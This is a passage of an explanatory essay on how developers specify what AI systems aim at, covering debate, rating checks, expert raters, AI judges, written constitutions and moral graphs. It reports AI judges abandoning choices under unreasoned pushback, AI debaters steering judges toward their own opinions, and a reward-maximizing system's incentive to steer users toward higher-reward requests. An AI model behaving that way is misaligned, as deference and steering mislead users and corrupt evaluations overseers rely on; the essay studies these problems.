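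Facts can also resolve a choice that seemed to depend on values. Suppose the debaters show the judge that users find the cautious answer much less worrying than the judge had assumed, which raises its score for peace of mind from 4 to 7. The cautious answer now wins whenever safety gets more than a quarter of the weight. The judge still hasn't decided whether to give safety one half or two thirds of the weight, but the cautious answer wins either way.

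For conflicts that remain, a good debate may bring a judge closer to the view they would reach after careful reflection. Someone weighing tact against bluntness alone may never consider that a tactful answer could let a friend lose their savings, or that a blunt one could make a friend stop asking for advice. Debaters have an incentive to raise points the other side would rather leave out. If such a point changes the judge's mind, and the judge still agrees with it later, it seems wrong to dismiss the new preference just because the debate helped form it.

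This is a good argument for letting people hear both sides, but a judge's change of mind doesn't show which part of the debate caused it. Liu and colleagues found that style alone can change judges' verdicts on questions of fact, even though evidence can help them resist its influence. A judge with no settled view on a question of value may be easier to sway.

### What evidence on values would look like

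Researchers testing debate on questions of value would have no answer key, but they could start with a question that people answer differently depending on how it is presented. In the earlier example of two rating screens, 48% of people chose answer A on one screen and 62% on the other. Some people on each screen could read a debate while others spend the same time on unrelated text. Among those who read the debate, the 14-point gap should shrink if debate brings people closer to a considered view, and grow if it mainly strengthens whatever the screen brought to mind.

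A smaller gap could also mean that both groups had followed the more persuasive debater. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), one of the few studies to use subjective questions, found that AI models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Two copies of one model debating a question of value could therefore lead everyone toward the model's opinion. The study used AI judges, so its results don't show how strongly people would respond.

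To check for this, researchers could use debaters from different developers, change which side speaks last, and give each side the persuasive styles that Liu and colleagues tested. They could also let the opponent respond to those styles. None of these changes should much affect a judge who responds to the reasons themselves.

Agreement after a group discussion would be weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently. Carro and colleagues put three copies of one AI model on a panel after a debate and required them to agree. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When agreement wasn't required, judges who had been right changed their answers somewhat more often than those who had been wrong. People might conform less than these models did, but researchers should still record each person's view before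 any discussion.

As with chatbot users, researchers could check whether people keep their new view after learning how the debaters tried to persuade them. Those who could also give a reason that mattered to them would provide better evidence than those who only repeated their earlier choice. The experiment should also include people who already have firm, well-informed views. If a debate changed their views just as easily when neither side offered a new fact or reason, it would probably be persuading people more than helping them think.

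Researchers should also let judges answer that they have no settled preference. Otherwise, a method that pushed everyone to choose would look more successful than one that helped people see that their reasons were evenly balanced. If careful debates from different sources kept leading similar people to different answers, those people may have had no considered view for the debates to bring out.

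## Other ways of specifying what an AI system should aim at

Debate and similar methods can help a rater judge an answer, but they don't determine what the rater prefers if the rater has never formed a preference. Developers can instead measure preferences more carefully, choose different judges, or write down what they want. None of these options is much use unless it makes the result depend less on how the question is asked. Each also lets someone decide whatever the ratings leave open.

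### Checking ratings before training on them

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into ordinary rating work. The cheapest check is to show raters some items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents a judgment, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. A developer can also reword 10% to 15% of the items, reverse the order of the answers, and let raters say they are unsure.

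| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an item | Guessing, carelessness or an unstable view | Raters who remember their first answer |
| Rewording an item | A preference that depends on the wording | The effect of wordings nobody tested |
| Reversing the order | A habit of picking whichever answer comes first | Other effects of the screen |
| Offering "unsure" | Raters who know they have no view | Raters who form a view on the spot and believe in it |

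Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to distinguish a rater who guesses from one who is nearly always consistent, but too few to make much finer distinctions. If a rater would repeat 75% of their choices in the long run, a 20-item test will usually give a figure between 55% and 95%.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning is also hard. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" mean much the same thing, but "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a requirement to "Is this response accurate?", so a rater who answers those two differently may still be consistent.

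None of the checks detects a rater who consistently misreads the criterion. Suppose a company uses "helpful" to mean practical, but a rater takes it to mean informative. This rater will pick the more informative answer every time, whichever order the answers appear in. Rewording the criterion as "assist the user effectively" may not reveal the problem, because that phrase could be misread in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters in interviews what they think the criterion means, and testing whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters, although that test could miss a misreading that every group shares.

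Once a developer has found the unstable answers, the usual proposal is to give them less weight in training. Suppose 30 of 100 raters have firm views about the two answers to the user with the cough: 20 favour the cautious answer and 10 the confident one. The other 70 raters' choices depend on which screen they see. On one screen 30 of them choose the cautious answer, and on another 45 do, so the cautious answer's share among all 100 raters is 50% on the first screen and 65% on the second. If the developer gives those 70 raters no weight, the share is 67% on both.

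This removes the influence of the screen, but only by letting 30 people decide for everyone. People with firm views may also differ from the rest. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent raters were also stricter, so giving them more weight would have made the verdicts stricter. The researchers acknowledge that checks can't recover a preference someone doesn't have, and they leave open whether weighting the ratings produces a better reward model.

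### Expert raters and scoring guides

A developer can also hire more knowledgeable raters, which helps when ratings serve as what Coyne calls evidence of a fact. For example, an engineer can recognize a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor that many raters would miss.

Scoring guides help by making the question more specific. When Anthropic's researchers collected ratings in 2022, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In work described by Coyne from the same year, Google DeepMind's researchers asked whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend rating accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. If raters have to give an overall verdict, the guide can specify which quality takes priority.

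A guide that sets the weights can prevent the screen from influencing them. Using the earlier scores for the two answers about the cough, the cautious answer wins if the guide gives safety 60% of the weight, and the confident one wins if it gives safety 50%. Raters who follow the same guide will agree on any screen, because whoever wrote the guide has already made the decision. Their agreement is evidence that the guide is clear, but not that 60% is a better weight than 50%.

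Experts may have more settled preferences as well as more knowledge. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with coughs has seen both needless worry and late diagnoses, while most raters have not. That experience could help the doctor weigh safety against reassurance more carefully, but patients might still weigh them differently. Experts may also lack a settled view on an unfamiliar question, such as how a chatbot should speak to millions of people it can't examine.

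A company may hire experts as raters because they know things its designers don't. If it then selects raters for agreeing with the designers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, it may screen out the people who would have corrected the designers.

### AI judges

An AI judge can apply a scoring guide to millions of answers without getting tired. It can also judge the same pair of answers again with no record of its first verdict, so memory can't make it look more consistent than it is. Because each judgment costs little, a developer can try dozens of wordings of the question and present the two answers in both orders. These advantages help developers find out how much a verdict depends on how the question is asked.

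AI judges can still be easy to influence. When Wu gave fifteen models a false account of their own choices, nine almost always corrected it, but the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. A coding error spoiled this test for two models. The other thirteen gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Several models that had reliably corrected a false account of their choice abandoned the choice itself when someone disagreed.

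The message gave no reason for preferring the other answer, so the models were deferring to the speaker. Deferring could be sensible when a user is describing their own taste, but it is a serious fault in a judge. A company's grading program wouldn't normally send its judge a message like this, so the 91.4% doesn't mean that AI judges get most ordinary comparisons wrong. The result matters more when the judge reads text meant to persuade it, as in a debate. The models Wu tested are also no longer current, and newer ones may defer less.

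Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept the false account when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the answer that the dataset's human annotator rejected, so the false account credited the model with the annotator's preferred answer. Some models may have accepted it because that answer seemed better on a second look.

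Developers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Ghafouri and colleagues object that if people had no real view of an item, matching their answers proves nothing. An AI judge may also have learned its standards partly from earlier human ratings, along with the effects of how raters were asked for them. Whoever wrote the judge's instructions and the company that trained it determine much of the rest of its standards.

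### Written principles

A company can instead write down how it wants a model to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) publicly describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, several of which it lists as authors. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the document consists mostly of broad principles but also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make bioweapons.

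Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also uses it to produce data that can train later models. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Training therefore still involves comparing answers, but a model with written principles now makes the comparisons instead of a rater.

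OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In August 2026 the company revised the document's guidance on false premises and on how models should relate to teenagers (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Written principles don't depend on the layout of a rating screen, but the people who write them also form judgments in response to particular questions and examples. A team that drafts guidance on honesty after discussing a friend about to lose their savings might put more weight on bluntness than a team that has just discussed a bereavement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may react differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they treat as equivalent. The two principles arguably differ, since honesty might require an adviser to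 volunteer a fact that they could leave out without deceiving anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered.

People who write down what an AI system should aim at have advantages over raters. They can spend months on a question, test a draft on awkward cases and come back to it later. When the company publishes the document, outsiders can object to a particular sentence, which is much harder to do with a hundred thousand separate choices by raters.

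The company decides what the principles say. Anthropic calls its constitution "the final authority" on its vision for Claude, and warns that its models won't always live up to it. OpenAI has consulted outsiders in pilot studies, where about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. They weren't representative of the public, but their responses led to some changes.

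No written set of principles covers every case, so the people who write it don't decide everything. When two principles conflict, or when it is unclear whether a word like "harmful" applies, the model has to interpret the text. Coyne points out that it does so partly from the vast amount of human writing in its training data. It may be drawing on community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture of the two, and the company may not know which.

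### Asking people for their reasons

The public could choose the principles instead. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, people submitted statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on each other's. The statements that won broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that people can agree on such statements without having the same value in mind. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to find out what people thought should be taken into account in a good answer.

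Five hundred Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted advice, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone who asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the person offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about the good thing behind it or a time when the person had acted on it.

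GPT-4 summarized each interview as a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the person could edit. On the abortion question, one criterion was whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing another agenda. Another was whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. A chatbot could do both, so these criteria are easier to reconcile than "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader".

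Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. A new value counted as wiser if it made the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what mattered about the old one or by balancing it against something else. Each majority judgment became a link in a network of values called the "moral graph". The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

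The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages that passes credit along links. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgments. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments, although nobody had named these participants as experts. It fell slightly under a simple count of votes.

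About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. People who had started with ideological statements felt just as well represented as the others. These results are a good sign for legitimacy, but they don't show that the values existed before the interview. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but one would expect that whether the interview had uncovered their values or helped to create them.

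The stories are the weakest part of the design. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story about a person moving in the opposite direction. If most readers thought that person had become wiser too, the link would reflect the storytelling more than the values. The graph contained only one small loop, which suggests that people's judgments were consistent, but GPT-4 also chose which changes people read about and may have left out ones that would have created more loops.

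This method replaces a quick question with a long conversation, so people have more chance to notice what they care about, but the AI interviewer can also influence them more. Participants decide which values rank highest, but the researchers chose the requests and defined wisdom, and GPT-4 wrote the cards and stories. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so it's unclear whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

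Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to help groups agree. In experiments published in 2024, people in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. An AI system drafted a statement meant to win the support of a small group, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. Such a statement could guide a chatbot on a contested subject. However, people who accept the same wording may still disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

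### Leaving unsettled questions open

An AI system could also leave choices to the people it assists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that a good assistant shouldn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one situation carries over to another. When the options are hard to compare, the assistant should help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best.

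A chatbot may not know what a user wants because it hasn't learned the user's firm preference, in which case it can ask. But the user may also not have decided yet, and then the wording of the question can affect the answer. In the cough example, a chatbot that asks "Do you want to be sure it's nothing serious?" encourages the user to put safety first, while one that asks "Do you want a straight answer?" encourages them to put clarity first. Deferring to the user leaves the decision with the person it affects but doesn't remove the influence of the wording. The chatbot could reduce that influence by explaining what the user would give up with each option.

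A company would still have to decide when the chatbot should ask. A chatbot that asked about every trade-off would be exhausting, and one that stopped to ask in an emergency could be dangerous. The chatbot would also have to make some choices without asking, such as whether to word a question bluntly or gently.

The standard way of training a system also gives it a reason not to defer. Suppose the reward R depends on the situation s and on the context c, such as what the user has asked for. If the system cares about its total reward over time, it maximizes

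R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

If an AI system earns 9 points for a typical summary and 5 for a typical tax answer, it can gain 4 points by steering a user from asking about tax to asking for a summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts. Such a system would prefer a good tax answer to a bad one, but would have no preference between answering a tax question and writing a summary. It would therefore have no reason to steer the user. They say it remains unclear how to build this at scale, and accept that a system might avoid such incentives in other ways, such as by staying uncertain about what it should maximize.

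### Norms for a role, and the case for keeping ratings

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose chatbot should aim to be a good assistant, which includes respecting the user's values and refusing to harm other people for the user's benefit.

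On this view, ratings are evidence about a standard. A rater may be asked which answer follows the instructions better, rather than which one they would like to receive. Someone who dislikes small talk can still recognize a friendly reply. This partly answers the first premise of the argument against relying on ratings, because a standard can exist before the rating even if the rater has no preference of their own. When the standard is clear, a judgment that changes with the rating interface is a mistake, and better instructions or more knowledgeable raters can correct it.

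Many standards are not that clear. Most people agree that a good assistant is honest and considerate, but this doesn't determine how bluntly it should criticize someone's business plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms. They expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where there is no agreement, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to work out what those norms are, and the result could again depend on how that person phrases the question.

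Ratings would still be useful. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories, most may say yes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as good evidence of what users would enjoy, but not of what the chatbot should do, and suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. When asking about harm, a company might give more weight to ratings from the people most likely to suffer it, who often know more about its effects.

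Ghafouri and colleagues criticise RLHF but don't want developers to abandon it. They accept that a choice someone makes in 75% of contexts can be a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also think it's reasonable to train on ratings for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people usually know how they want to trade time against comfort or correctness against length.

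Most of the alternatives still rely on judging particular answers. Claude ranks responses under Anthropic's constitution, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that annotators or a language model could rate how well an answer fits a value from their graph. Comparing specific answers can also reveal disagreements that people miss when they discuss only a written principle. Two people who both want a chatbot to be "honest but kind" may not realize they mean different things until they have to choose between the two answers about the business plan.
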